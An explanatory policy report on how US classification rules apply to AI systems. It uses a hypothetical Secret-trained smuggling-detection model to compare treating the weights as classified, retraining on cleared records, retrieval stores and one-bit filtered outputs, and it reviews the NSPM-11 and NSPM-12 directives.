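The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, sets government-wide standards for classifying and protecting information. In a notice dated 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) told agencies that all existing rules on classified information apply to AI systems. The notice also covers controlled unclassified information, which has legal limits on who may see it.

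ISOO prohibits staff from entering either kind of information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or "otherwise connected" to environments not accredited for that information. Read literally, this could rule out a model that another agency runs, or a model on a Secret network that has an approved link to an unclassified network. The word "otherwise" suggests that the test is accreditation, so both could be acceptable. ISOO advises agencies to have their information, security and classification staff settle such questions together.

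The notice describes three common types of AI system. An open system may learn from its users, while a closed system changes only when its developers change it. A one-way system takes in outside information but does not spread what users tell it beyond their session or a boundary set by the administrator. These categories are useful for thinking about conversation memory, but they can mislead. ISOO gives pre-trained models without updates as an example of a closed system, yet an assistant built on such a model may still save its users' conversations.

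ISOO did not say how to classify weights. A closed model fine-tuned on Secret reports would fit its definition and could still repeat them.

### A fine-tuned model that another agency wants

Suppose an intelligence agency fine-tunes a commercial model on 30,000 Secret reports about smuggled missile parts. The model becomes good at recognizing suspicious shipping records. A customs agency wants the model for inspectors who have no clearances and work on an unclassified network.

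The cautious approach is to treat the weights as Secret. No public rule explicitly requires this, but under the executive order on classified information, new material must carry the classification of any secrets it restates or puts into a new form. Weights that can reproduce a report arguably do that. The customs agency could then use the model only on a Secret network, with cleared staff. The intelligence agency would have to keep the weights there even if they retained almost no classified information, because it could not prove that. It also could not rely on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) cites repeated findings that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it, so others can recover it.

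The customs agency could instead get its own version, trained on records that officials have cleared for release. The developers would have to start from the original commercial model, because the fine-tuned one would still contain classified information. The Army has built models this way. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes a model trained only on unclassified, publicly released text and considers it very unlikely to produce more highly classified content, but warns that such a model could combine unclassified facts into classified information.

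Retraining has two drawbacks: someone has to review the records, and the signs that would help inspectors most may be Secret. If the developers had the Secret model write new training examples, each example would be a downward transfer and need its own review. They could instead retrain on the Secret reports with differential privacy, but no public rule sets the value of ε that would make the weights releasable.

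Both agencies would have had an easier choice if the first had never fine-tuned the model. That agency could have kept the reports in a searchable store on the Secret network and given customs the same commercial model with a separate store of cleared records. Brian Raymond, head of the data company Unstructured, favors retrieval because it can limit analysts to the data their jobs require, according to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes using retrieval to enforce NATO clearance levels.

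This keeps the secrets out of the weights, but the inspectors would not benefit from the Secret reports. Even on the Secret network, a model that reads ten reports at a time may miss a pattern it would have learned from fine-tuning on all 30,000. The agency's instructions to the model could be Secret too, if they list the signs of smuggling.

Finally, the intelligence agency could keep the model and release only filtered outputs. Customs would send each shipping record up through a cross-domain solution and get back "inspect" or "do not inspect". Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers a day could reveal at most 125 bytes, about the length of a sentence. A written explanation could reveal far more, and a filter for code names would miss a paraphrase.

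Even one-bit answers can expose a pattern. An intruder using an inspector's account could submit the same record 50 times with small changes to learn which detail triggers an inspection, so the agency should limit near-identical queries. An official also has to decide beforehand that the answers can be released, because smugglers might work out what the government knows from the containers it opens.

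Yes-or-no answers are probably the best choice for this model because they give inspectors some benefit from the Secret reports without moving the weights. The answers would stop if the link between the networks failed, so customs should also have a version of the model trained on cleared records. For its next model, the intelligence agency would do better to keep its secrets in a data store and fine-tune only on material it could release.

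### Orders for exchanges and cross-domain standards

In section 2(b) of NSPM-11, President Trump told national security agencies to share customized and internally developed AI with one another "where possible". Section 4(f) made the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of War and Energy, and the NSA Director responsible for joint exchanges of data and models, which are due to start by 3 October 2026. The exchanges must be "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separately protected networks.

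On a modest reading of that phrase, the officials could put a catalog on each network that offers only what the network may hold. A commercial model could then appear in every catalog, while one fine-tuned on Secret reports would appear only at Secret and above. On a more ambitious reading, they could let models move between networks in both directions, which would require a way to decide when weights may move to a network with a lower classification. NSPM-11 does not provide one, and the exchanges must be consistent with existing authorities. A classified annex, due on 3 September, may give more detail.

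There is no public sign that the exchanges have begun. But outsiders would not be able to see a catalog on a classified network, and the officials could have met the deadline to "initiate" the exchanges with a small pilot.

NSPM-12 directs the NSA Director, as National Manager, to set requirements for cross-domain solutions through the Committee on National Security Systems, develop better standards for them, and advise the agencies that use them. National Law Review tells contractors to expect updated standards. The memorandum sets no deadline for the requirements and does not mention AI models or weights. No new requirements appear to be public.

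The National Manager's task also includes separating classification levels "on the same system", which could eventually cover a single model used by people with different clearances. Research on this is at an early stage. Training a separate model for each level is the simplest method, but *DOMBA* reports that it can make the models much less useful, because each has less data to learn from. *DOMBA* combines two models trained on documents from different access levels, so that a secret found in only one model's training data is unlikely to appear in an answer. Vanagas and colleagues switch off parts of a single model for particular users. They found that combining restrictions could damage the model even when each was harmless alone. Their method also assumes that users cannot alter the weights, so it would not make a model safe to hand over.

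Another provision of NSPM-12 may help the customs agency sooner. It gave the committee until 10 September 2026 to report on providing civilian agencies with cloud services at the Secret and Top Secret levels. If the customs agency had such a service, it could get security clearances for a few inspectors and let them use the Secret model there. That would be easier than proving that the weights were safe to move to a lower classification level.
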